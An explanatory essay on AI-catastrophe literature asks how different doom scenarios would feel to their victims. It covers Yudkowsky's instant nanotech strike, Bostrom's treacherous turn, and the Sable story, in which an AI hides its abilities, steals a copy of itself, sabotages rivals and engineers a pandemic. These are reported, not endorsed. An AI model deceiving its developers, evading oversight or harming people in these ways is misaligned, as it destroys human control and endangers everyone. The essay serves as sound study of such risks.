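# How an AI catastrophe would feel to the people living through it: what the literature claims

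## The kinds of AI catastrophe and the questions to ask of each

An AI catastrophe is a civilization-wide or species-wide disaster that artificial intelligence causes or helps people to cause. Researchers have discussed the possibility for more than twenty years, and it is now usually called "doom" for short. The word covers very different events. In some accounts everyone on Earth dies within the same second, while in others people lose their jobs, savings and political influence over several decades. A smaller body of work deals with futures in which people, or digital minds resembling people, go on living in misery.

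These futures may be about equally bad in terms of what humanity would lose, but they would feel very different to the people living through them. Instant death leaves no time for fear or pain, whereas a forty-year decline would take up most of an adult life, and people would have to work, plan and raise children during it. Someone who hears only that there is a "10 percent chance of doom" can't tell which of these futures the speaker expects.

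### The basic terms

Most of the accounts begin with superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The usual worry is that such an AI would be misaligned, with aims that go seriously against what its developers intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a system could do catastrophic harm without being conscious or hostile, for instance because controlling resources helps it achieve some other objective. An indifferent system would have no reason either to cause pain for its own sake or to avoid causing it.

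In an AI takeover, misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans, whether or not anyone dies. The related term "loss of control" doesn't imply deaths either. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition and adds that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction. The outcomes could range from dystopia to the complete marginalization of humanity.

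Extinction is the death of every human, so a disaster that killed billions but left some survivors would not count. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish extinction from the loss of a population's ability to reproduce. After such a loss, the last people might live out ordinary lifespans knowing that nobody would be born after them.

Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose the ability to steer their own future. They may stay alive, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that they may even be numerous, healthy and materially prosperous. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, so it includes disempowerment as well as extinction. An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, usually far beyond anything in history.

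Writers do not keep to these meanings. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk", the common abbreviation of existential risk, to mean only extinction by AI. He tells readers this, but many people use the word just as narrowly without saying so. A comfortable population that had lost all say over its future would have suffered an existential catastrophe under the wider definition, but not under Gowers's.

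### Three threat models

A threat model is an account of how harm would come about. The oldest and best-known one is the sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize control so quickly that humans have little chance to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes this as the conventional picture of existential catastrophe from AI and contrasts it with newer accounts, several from 2025, in which humans gradually lose influence over the main systems of society.

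That slower process is called gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state, without a coup. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces how one version would affect households. Businesses and governments adopt AI widely because it is useful, and people lose the work they live on and can no longer afford basic survival needs. Regulators would find it hard to intervene early, since most people want the capable AI that starts the process.

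The third model is prolonged turbulence, in which years of overlapping harms, such as attacks, wars, economic shocks and repression, weaken society. No single shock has to be catastrophic, but each one leaves institutions less able to absorb the next. Eventually, a critical event causes a collapse that a healthier society might have avoided.

The models can combine. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a catastrophe could speed up disempowerment, and that growing dependence on AI could leave people with fewer ways to stop a catastrophe. The speed of a catastrophe also doesn't determine how much people would suffer. AIs might seize power in an afternoon, with deaths spread over years or no deaths at all.

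### Going extinct and being extinct

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process or event by which humanity disappears, from Being Extinct, the state that follows, much as we distinguish dying from being dead. People live through the process for some length of time, and they may be frightened, ill, hungry or unaware. Many philosophers consider the state that follows a terrible loss, but no human would be there to feel it. Any experience of extinction therefore belongs to the process, which shrinks to almost nothing if the extinction is instantaneous.

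Torres also holds that catastrophes that cause extinction differ in kind from those that don't. For the people living through one, the difference could be in what they can hope for. Victims of a war or an epidemic can expect that their children, their town or at least somebody somewhere will survive, but people who know that everyone is about to die don't have that comfort, whatever their own physical condition.

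Most writing on AI risk asks whether the end will come and what humanity would lose by it, but not what the process would be like. This pattern goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the paper that first defined existential risk. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, graded risks by their probability, scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly each person would be affected). He divided intensity into two grades, "endurable" and "terminal", and his examples of a terminal outcome for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison. Most people would consider these very different experiences, but they share a grade because each radically and irreversibly reduces a person's chance of living the life they aspire to.

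At the scale of the species, Bostrom classes a Nazi-style regime that ruled for a decade as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, although he calls the prospect extremely horrible. The philosopher Toby Ord later defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes this definition and notes that it excludes a stable worldwide totalitarian regime that people still had some very small chance of overthrowing. Generations could live and die under such a regime without an existential catastrophe having occurred, while a painless end to the species would be one. Bostrom and Ord wanted to single out losses that no later generation could repair. Their definitions do that well, but they are a poor guide to how much anyone would suffer.

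Bostrom says little about the process of catastrophe in his scenario of a badly programmed superintelligence. Someone gives the machine a mathematical problem, and it converts the whole solar system into a computer to solve it. Bostrom covers the death of the person who posed the problem in half a sentence, without saying whether that person has a second or a month to live, or understands what is happening. He also sorts his four classes of existential disaster (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers) by outcome. A crunch is any future in which human life continues but humanity can never develop into something greater, so both quiet farming villages and permanent famine would count.

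*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a more recent review of the field, found something similar. It reserves the label "strict" loss of control for events that cause "maximum damage or suffering" and that nobody can contain, with extinction as the main example. Damage and suffering can differ, however, because a quick extinction might involve less suffering than a catastrophe with many survivors. The playbook also reports that writers describe these extreme scenarios less often than milder ones. The reasons it gives are that the many unknowns make a clear story hard to tell and that there may be few ways to reach extinction. An unclear story also leaves it unclear what people would experience. An author who writes only that everyone dies, for example, makes no claim about pain or duration, so readers imagine these for themselves.

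### Five questions

Five questions help to separate what an author states about the experience of a catastrophe from what a reader has supplied.

- How long does it take? The answer should cover the whole period of harm, including any disorder before the first mass deaths and any years in which the survivors dwindle. The length of the takeover itself may be only a small part of this.
- Do people know that it is happening? Some victims might never find out. Others might spend years expecting the end, and dread can do a good deal of harm to people who are still physically safe.
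- How do people die, or what else harms them? "Everyone dies" is compatible with many causes of death, some much slower than others. Poverty, imprisonment and the loss of any useful role are harms too, and they need no deaths at all.
- What happens to those left alive? Survivors might rebuild, live comfortably under AI rule, live badly under it, or die out later.
- Who suffers? The victims might be people alive now, people born later, or digital minds, among them uploads, which are digital copies of a person's mind that run on a computer. Philosophers disagree about whether a digital mind could suffer. An argument about vast numbers of such minds in the far future may have little bearing on what a reader should fear for their own family.

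Existing frameworks cover these questions only partly. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the condition of humanity by three quantities: biological survival, the capacity of civilization, and human agency, which they rate from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). They use this scheme to show that deaths alone cannot measure a catastrophe's severity, since a healthy population might be powerless forever and a devastated one might recover. The scheme covers most of the question about survivors, but it leaves out pain, fear and how long people experience them.

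### What a p(doom) figure measures

The estimates quoted in public leave out even more. P(doom) is a person's guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, often given without specifying which kind. The term reached a mass audience in September 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios explainer from that week, said that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. It then listed estimates ranging from around 20 percent for Elon Musk to 99.99 percent for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, without specifying which of the three meanings either man was using. It also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own figure is 10 to 20 percent, as saying that anyone who gives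 such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". A week later, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defined p(doom) for newsletter readers simply as the probability that AI causes human extinction.

The best-known figures refer to different outcomes. Another report from the same week, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), gives the wording of several. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out the guesses of a leading alignment researcher, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces a question from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

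| Who | Guess | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10%, within a decade | AI causes human extinction | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Paul Christiano | 20% | most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI | *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same period | *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* |
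| 1,321 AI researchers | median 5%, mean 16.2% | extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |

Christiano's two numbers show how easily different meanings of doom are confused. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his 46 percent among individual estimates of extinction risk, just before it warns that people define doom in different ways. His guess for the death of most humans is only 20 percent, and even that is not the same as extinction. Of those 20 points, 9 come from causes other than a takeover, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. The survey question has a different defect, because a researcher who expects everyone to die could give the same answer as one who expects everyone to live on without power.

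*Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on an effective altruism forum, asked people to pick the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The options ranged from a catastrophe of suffering, through extinction and a future in which an AI keeps a thousand humans in a space station forever, to a bloodless takeover after which human welfare rises rapidly. About 80 percent of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom, though the group was too small and self-selected to represent anyone else. One participant estimated that, if someone builds human-level AI, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life and a 60 percent chance of disempowerment without one. That person's p(doom) is 15 percent if doom requires mass loss of life and 75 percent if it includes disempowerment.

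Forecasters avoid this kind of vagueness by fixing a measurable outcome and a deadline. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast losses of a stated size, from a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. These forecasts count only deaths, so they don't distinguish sudden deaths from slow ones.

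Sienicki and Sienicki write out the standard relation between probability and loss, which shows where suffering would have to enter. If E is the catastrophe and L the loss it brings, with no loss counted when E does not happen, then

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E].

The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it occurs. A p(doom) figure is at best a guess at the probability. The average loss depends on how many people would suffer, how badly and for how long, and none of the figures in the table includes an estimate of it. Two people could both put the probability of extinction at 10 percent while one expects it to be over in a second and the other expects ten years of famine.

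## Everyone dead within the same second: Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario

The best-known picture of a sudden AI catastrophe comes from a few sentences in *AGI Ruin*, an essay Eliezer Yudkowsky posted online in June 2022. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than twenty years. AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The essay lists his reasons for thinking such a system will kill everyone if developers carry on as they are.

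In the scenario, an AI reaches the internet and gets people who don't know they are dealing with an AI to make some very small, simple machines. Those machines build better ones, which Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria" although they would not be alive. The new machines copy themselves, spread around the world through the air and hide in people's bloodstreams. Nobody notices anything until a preset moment, when the machines act and everyone dies.

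Yudkowsky had explained the timing in 2021. An AI that attacked openly would give people a chance to respond in a way it had not foreseen, so it would do better to stay hidden until it was almost certain to win and then kill everyone at once. Until then, perhaps for a week, life would carry on as normal for people who had already lost without knowing it. In this reasoning, the attack is fast in order to protect the AI's plan, not to spare anyone pain.

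### The wording of the claim

Yudkowsky closes the scenario by writing that losing a conflict with such a powerful mind "looks at least as deadly as" a case in which everyone on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". The comparison is about how many people would die and how little chance they would have of preventing it, although the second phrase on its own sounds like a forecast of how they will die. The sentence could also be true of a plague that took ten years to kill the last human, since that would be just as deadly.

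He also calls the scenario his "lower-bound model" of how an AI would kill everyone. Since he can think of this plan himself, he expects a far more capable planner to find one that serves its own purposes at least as well. But a plan that suited the AI better might be slower, and it might cause the people it killed more or less suffering.

Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky judges outcomes by survival alone. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and he would settle for a powerful AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Taken literally, the survival standard would count a disaster that left a few thousand miserable survivors as a success and a painless extinction as a complete failure. Yudkowsky was trying to convey how far he thinks researchers are from keeping anyone alive, and he didn't need to rank ways of dying to do that.

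Yudkowsky therefore does not claim in the essay that death would be painless. "Falls over dead" describes what an onlooker would see. Someone whose brain stopped at once would feel nothing, but a person can also collapse and stay conscious for a while. In 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that a tiny dose of a natural poison for each person would be enough. The poison he named paralyses the breathing muscles, which takes hours or days in ordinary poisonings, though an AI might find something faster.

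### Earlier versions of the strike

The fear that tiny machines could destroy all life is much older than the essay. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about building things molecule by molecule, and coined the name "gray goo" for self-copying machines that multiply out of control. In 2015 Tim Urban calculated on his blog, Wait But Why, that a machine that fed on living matter and copied itself every 100 seconds would need about 130 doublings, or roughly three and a half hours, to consume all life on Earth. He also imagined a terrorist who lets the machines spread unnoticed for a few weeks and then sets them off everywhere, in which case they would need only 90 minutes.

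This scenario already includes the hidden spread and the common signal, but its 90 minutes would leave people ample time to be terrified. Drexler dismissed the idea, telling Urban by email that it "belongs with the zombies".

Bostrom gave the AI version its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to one of the chapters, lists the stages. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, and it eventually takes over the work and becomes vastly more capable. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be nice and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly, which Bostrom suggests could begin with a "strike" that wipes out humanity using weapons it has already spread around the world. His examples are nerve gas and target-seeking robots like mosquitoes, both appearing everywhere at a preset time.

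Bostrom wanted an example of an attack too sudden and uniform to resist. Nerve gas kills quickly but not gently, and people might well see the robots coming. He also considers an AI so secure that it doesn't bother to attack anyone. Humans then die because its construction projects cover the Earth and destroy their habitat, perhaps within days or weeks, which would give them time to understand what was happening.

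Urban turned Bostrom's stages into a short story. A start-up trains an AI called Turry to write marketing cards in convincing handwriting, and the staff connect it to the internet for an hour to learn slang. A month later they notice an odd smell in the office. They begin to cough and collapse, and within five minutes they are all dead. The same thing happens in every town on Earth, killing more than 99 percent of humanity within an hour and the rest by the end of the day. Urban explains afterwards that Turry had secretly covered the planet with tiny machines that all released poison gas at the same moment.

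In Urban's story, the machines act at the same moment, but people die at different times. Most have some minutes of distress and can see everyone around them collapsing too. The last 1 percent of the 2015 population would be about 70 million people, and some of them would live on for hours knowing that nearly everyone else was dead. Urban doesn't describe what those hours are like. Yudkowsky's 2022 version has the same hidden spread and common signal, but everyone dies within the same second instead of over a day, and it mentions no symptoms.

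### The dispute over the machines

To kill eight billion people in the same second, an AI would need a weapon already in place beside or inside each of them. The speed of Yudkowsky's scenario therefore depends on atomically precise manufacturing, a technology nobody has built. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), the charity evaluator GiveWell found no consensus on whether it was feasible. Few academics were working on it directly, though research was active in related subjects such as DNA nanotechnology.

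In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) looked for the science behind Yudkowsky's phrase "diamondoid bacteria", which seems to go back only to a Twitter post of September 2021. The nearest real research was a project of the early 2000s whose members hoped to build diamond-like structures by positioning atoms mechanically, and to have tiny factories on the market by 2030. Nearly all of their output was theoretical. In one simulated test, a tool had to deposit a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and the better of two designs failed four times out of five. A later paper reported that it worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It spent ten months on diamond, obtained a few poor images of the surface and switched to silicon.

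Based on this history, titotal guessed that such factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty concluded that "marauding swarms of nanobots" would not be here anytime soon. Enthusiasts also have a poor forecasting record in this field. In 1999, Yudkowsky predicted that the technology would arrive by 2010. *Grey goo is unlikely* adds more general obstacles. For example, a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, so a machine that needed a rare material would have trouble multiplying outdoors. Defenders of Drexler's designs reply that several of these obstacles apply only to other kinds of machine.

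The 60-year guess is weak evidence against Yudkowsky because it projects forward the pace of human research, and his scenario starts with a superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, made this point in reply to titotal, arguing that what matters is whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem within a few years. He guessed, wildly by his own account, that there is about a 50 percent chance we will see some kind of very powerful miniature factory and about a 5 percent chance we will see a diamond-like one. He put the chance that a self-copying diamond-like factory is possible in principle at 80 percent, while titotal put it somewhere between 0 and 10 percent. Both were at least 95 percent confident that some material would allow self-copying machines more impressive than bacteria, though titotal had no idea how much more impressive.

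Their main disagreement was about laboratories. titotal argued that experiments would slow down an AI working in secret, because human staff work at human speed and people would need years to build a fully automated laboratory. Kokotajlo answered that the staff would only serve as the AIs' hands, and that a million superintelligences with an obedient country behind them might automate the work in a year or two. But he accepted that the job would probably be "significantly harder" in secret, and titotal asked whether nobody in this obedient country would tip off the rest of the world. Kokotajlo's reply makes the scenario more believable but the attack less of a surprise. If an entire country is openly working for AIs, people elsewhere will have time to be afraid, even if the final attack takes only a second.

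Yudkowsky joined the same discussion in November 2023. He wrote that he had mostly switched to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to assemble diamond atom by atom. Covalent bonds are the strong links that hold atoms together in diamond and many other materials, so he was no longer specifying diamond, but the rest of his claim was unchanged.

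He and his co-author, Nate Soares, set out a fuller defence in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main evidence comes from living things. Algae are microscopic, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day, so small self-copying machines are possible. Evolution can only modify what already exists, in small steps that each bring some advantage, so they expect a deliberate designer to do much better. They point out that cells consist largely of proteins, whose folded shapes depend on weak forces that they compare to static cling. Critics object that strong bonds run along the whole length of a protein and that its flexibility is part of what makes it useful.

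Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that physical possibility "is no proof that engineers will be able to do it". Algae show that the machines could copy themselves, but no organism has ever spread unnoticed through all of humanity and then killed everyone on a signal.

A more general defence appeared years earlier in *For FAI*, a forum debate about whether nanotechnology was a wise example to use. One participant argued that nanotechnology was only one of about a dozen technologies an AI might invent or exploit, so there was a high chance that at least one would work. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a second forum discussion of the 2023 post, titotal likewise claimed only to have examined one proposed weapon, not to have debunked AI risk as a whole. Both points are fair, but they defend only the prediction that everyone dies. An engineered disease, a war or the loss of the food supply might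 kill as many people as the tiny machines, but not within a second.

### If the AI had to use slower means

Even an AI that had the machines might have reasons to wait. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post from the research group AI Impacts, quotes Yudkowsky's sentence and argues that an AI that killed everybody tomorrow would soon break down itself. (TAI stands for transformative AI, one powerful enough to change the world.) AI systems run on electricity from power stations that people operate, and on specialised chips that wear out in about five to seven years. Chipmakers depend on a worldwide chain of suppliers, and much of the necessary skill exists only in the heads of experienced engineers.

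The AI could first learn to do all of this work on its own. But to be confident of success, it would have to practise, and people are more likely to notice an AI running its own chip factories and power grid than one lying about its aims. A commenter replied that the post overlooked many partial solutions that an AI would find if it were really trying, but agreed that an AI seeking power would need humans for more than zero days and thought the number of days was an interesting question.

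During that period people would live with an AI that was steadily taking over the economy. They might see it as a boom if the AI was good at seeming friendly, or they might spend years in growing alarm. AI Impacts also considers an AI that enslaves the workers it needs, or wins them over completely, until it has learned their skills. The final attack could still be instant, but it would follow a long and perhaps frightening period.

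With a slower weapon, even less of the original scenario would hold. The AI could still prepare in secret, so the first victims might die without learning the cause. Everyone after them would hear the news, and the longer the killing took, the larger the share of humanity that would know what was coming. People would also fall ill or go hungry at different times, so some would nurse others and some would be left alone. The main story in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book uses slower means and involves disease and years of decline.

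To kill everyone within the same second, an AI would have to invent the machines, spread them everywhere undetected, learn to survive without human labour and find a way of killing that works almost immediately. A superintelligence might manage all of this, and no one has shown that it couldn't. If it failed at any of these steps, it might still kill everyone, but people would probably know about it before they died.

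### Whether an instant extinction would be bad

If an AI killed everyone at once, without pain or warning, nobody would suffer, grieve or know that humanity was ending. Torres has examined how philosophers would judge such a case, and their judgment depends partly on a very old dispute about death.

Some philosophers hold what Torres calls equivalence views, on which how bad extinction is depends entirely on the process of Going Extinct. If the process involves terrible suffering, the extinction is terrible, but if people simply chose to stop having children, there might be nothing bad about it. On these views, whether instant extinction is bad depends on whether death can harm the person who dies. Epicurus argued that it can't, because a dead person no longer exists to be harmed. Someone who accepted both positions would struggle to say what was bad about an instant, unforeseen extinction,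 since no one would suffer before or after it.

Anti-Epicureans believe that death harms people by taking away the life they would otherwise have had. Most of us likewise think that a healthy young woman murdered in her sleep has lost something enormous, even if she never woke. On this view, an instant extinction would harm about eight billion people in the same way. If they had an average of forty more years each, they would lose 320 billion years of life in total. An equivalence theorist who accepts this can call the one-second scenario a catastrophe without appealing to the future of the species.

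Further-loss theorists count what would be missing afterwards as well as the people who die. In the classic argument, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war rules out every later generation. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in the 1980s that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and 100-year lifespans. Other writers include digital people living throughout the universe and estimate at least 10^58. Some further-loss theorists care less about these numbers than about the end of science, art and friendship, or about projects that many generations have worked on and that would be left unfinished.

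Torres describes a third group, the pro-extinctionists, who believe a world without humans would be better than this one, usually because it would contain no human suffering. Nearly all of them still condemn killing people to bring it about, so they would not welcome the AI's attack either.

How people die matters most to equivalence theorists, who think a painless death within a second is far better than a year of famine, even if both end in extinction. Further-loss theorists can agree that the famine would be worse for the people in it. But many of them think the loss of the future outweighs even the most painful death of eight billion people, and that loss would be the same however quickly they died.

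## Years of disease and decline: the Sable story of 2025

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote about everyone falling dead within the same second. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a much slower extinction story in three chapters of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI called Sable escapes from a fictional company, starts a pandemic and keeps a shrinking population working for more than two years before humanity dies out.

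### The story from the victims' side

Nobody notices the beginning. The company, Galvanic, runs Sable overnight on 200,000 specialised AI chips to work on a batch of mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when the book came out. Sable finds a way to pass its aims on to later versions of itself, and it leaves the Riemann hypothesis unsolved to avoid attracting attention. The engineers are pleased with the results the next morning. Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and Sable steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching.

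For about the next five months, daily life barely changes. Sable works partly through Sable-mini, a smaller version that Galvanic offers to the public. It befriends lonely people, runs scams, influences lobbyists and takes remote jobs, using AI-generated video to get through the interviews. It also sabotages rival AI companies by stirring up scandals and corrupting their training runs. People who lost their savings or gained an online friend during these months would have no reason to think the two were connected.

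Then a virus gets out of a research institute in San Francisco. The police arrest a scientist who says he was trying to make a beneficial virus and that his AI gave him the idea. The infection feels like a mild cold, but about a month later it causes twelve kinds of cancer. By the time the authorities work this out, the virus has spread around the world. Existing drugs are in short supply and treat only eight of the twelve cancers. Anyone who'd had a cold in the previous few weeks would have to wait to see whether they developed cancer.

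People turn to Sable-mini for help. It can propose a personal treatment after studying a patient's genome for an hour, so the world devotes every available chip to the task. Within a week, researchers halve the time per patient. Even so, six months after the outbreak a tenth of humanity is dead, or about 830 million people at today's population. AI researchers die in especially large numbers because many of them were at a conference in San Francisco when the virus first spread. To the survivors, this might still look like a disaster that humanity was starting to overcome with AI's help.

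A year later the cancers come back despite the treatment. Factories have begun building humanoid robots to do the jobs of the dead, and they send out more as more people die. Yudkowsky and Soares then address the reader directly, writing that after another year your AI doctor tells you that you have cancer. Adding up the story's intervals puts this almost three years after Sable left the laboratory.

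Because these victims don't die instantly, they have time to nurse relatives, grieve, recover some hope and lose it again. They know that they are ill and that the population is shrinking, but they blame a human scientist and don't know that the AI treating them also made them ill.

### Why Sable needs people

Sable spares most people at first because it needs human workers for its chips and electricity and isn't clever enough to replace them quickly. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) puts its intelligence at about the level of a "moderately genius human". Sable would like to become more intelligent, but it faces the same alignment problem as its makers, because the usual training method might change its goals and it doesn't understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself by hand.

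Sable can't wait either, because some military laboratories keep their AI projects on networks it can't reach, and one of those laboratories might build a rival. Sable therefore tries to weaken human control without destroying the industries that keep it running. A disease that only Sable can treat lets it choose whom to save. The deaths also leave so many jobs empty that people stop resisting automation.

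Other writers have made the general argument without the story. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone for AI progress: a population of AIs that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Such AIs would need robots to run the mines, power stations and chip factories. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra added that AIs would seem to need this self-sufficiency before they could drive humans extinct. An AI that could seize power sooner would have a reason to keep some people alive.

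This reason applies only to an AI that cares about its own future. AI Impacts also cites the AI's need for human workers as a reason to doubt sudden extermination, but concedes that an AI without long-term goals might not mind destroying itself along with everyone else. However, such an AI would also have less reason to want control of the world.

An AI could also depend on humans without having to keep most of them alive. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people, or around 1 percent of humanity. Lee agrees that the number is large, since a modern economy depends on small jobs in many places. If a factory needs a metal from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. The workers would also need food and medical care, so an AI might have to spare many more people than it employed directly.

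Cotra also asked Lee about a later stage, in which about a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical tasks the AI tells them to. Lee thought the AI would need tens of millions of people, and he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra worries that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it could rely on a small group it had coerced or won over, and everyone else would no longer be protected by being useful.

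Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how long AIs will need humans. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median guess is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen. He expects that even after someone builds a robot with all the abilities of a human body, producing hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones would take another ten to twenty years. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies, so they could improve quickly as AI does.

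Lee thinks the Sable story moves too fast. Its robots are taking over the work of the dead within about two years, whereas a more realistic AI might have to keep people working for decades, long enough for children to grow up and have children of their own. Cotra thinks this period could be short, particularly if a superintelligence skipped the robots and invented tiny self-copying machines like those Sable eventually invents.

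An AI could also wait in hiding until it no longer needed anyone, as in the 2022 scenario, so neither forecast is an estimate of how long a catastrophe would last. An AI that depends on people has a reason to delay killing everyone, but it would need some other reason to start killing people early. In the story, that reason is the danger of a rival. A long decline like the one in the book becomes likely when an AI needs people but can't risk leaving them in control.

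### How the story ends

Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands how its own mind works. It rewrites itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to rewrite itself again, and soon becomes a superintelligence. It then spends about a week developing molecular factories far smaller than a cell. Later versions of these factories can double in number as often as once an hour. Sable no longer needs the people who have been maintaining the power stations alongside the robots.

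Yudkowsky and Soares think Sable would probably kill the remaining humans deliberately. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, lists the nerve poison botulinum toxin among the technologies that appear in this chapter. But Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how people could die as a side effect of industrial growth. Sable builds more and more fusion reactors until the main limit is getting rid of their heat, so it lets the Earth grow hotter and uses the oceans as coolant, boiling them away. Anyone who survived that would die when solar collectors destroyed the crops, or when a swarm of solar panels around the sun cut off the light.

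The machines could multiply faster than people could understand what was happening. If they doubled every hour and had enough energy and materials, a single kilogram of them would become more than a billion tonnes in forty hours. After thirty hours there would be only about a million tonnes, which might be easy to miss if it was spread across the planet. Most people could therefore go about their lives as usual until the last day.

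Dying from the side effects would take longer than dying in a deliberate attack, which could kill people within minutes. The heat would become deadly well before the oceans boiled, and people would feel it rising. If they lost their crops or sunlight instead, stored food might keep some of them alive for months. By then they would know something was terribly wrong, though they might never learn what Sable was building or why.

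### What the authors predict

In a short coda, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that only the story's ending is a prediction: if companies and countries go on racing to build superintelligence, humanity will lose. They don't expect the future to follow the rest of the plot, including the pandemic, the cancers and the three-year timetable. They compare this to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. You can't say which moves it will make, but you can be confident that it will beat you.

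*Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* says the story was deliberately written as "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from among the plausible ones. If Galvanic had simply told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, the story would have jumped from the opening of its first chapter to the superintelligence of its last. The book would have lost the years of illness, but its main claim would have been the same.

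*Why did you pick this setup?* gives further alternatives. In one, AI spreads gradually through the economy and people work around its faults, so things are mostly fine. Then, on an ordinary Tuesday, the AIs become capable of pushing humanity aside if they act together. People might have decades of normal life before that happens. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing than one, but that they had no room for them.

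Even the ending is more a prediction about who wins than about how people die. The authors call it their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible", but they describe the technologies in it as speculative. Some readers have nevertheless found a claim about suffering in the book. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a largely sympathetic review, gives the book's central claim as that we will all "die horrible deaths", though the book's title says only that everyone dies. The review later explains that the authors don't predict this particular scenario, so the horror comes from the example, not the main argument.

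### Objections to the plot

Several reviewers found it hard to believe that people would fail to notice what was happening. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that the plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting that an AI might be acting on its own. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks and blame human hackers. Galvanic does no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation, even though Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Kraus considers these assumptions unrealistic even for 2025 and much less plausible in a world with AI that advanced.

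If Kraus is right, people would experience these years differently. They might suspect the AI long before they could do anything about it, and would fear the system that was treating their families. Switching it off would also stop the treatment. Suspicion might save humanity if it came early enough, but after the outbreak it could make the decline more frightening without ending it.

Kraus also reads the plot as a list of chances to stop Sable. Galvanic could treat it as a warning when Sable starts thinking in a language nobody can interpret, Galvanic could guard its software better, and laboratories could tighten their security. The authors reply on the If Anyone Builds It website that they made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge, and that its remaining carelessness is partly just realistic. When asked whether the world would be better prepared if the story began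 later, they answer, "We can hope so."

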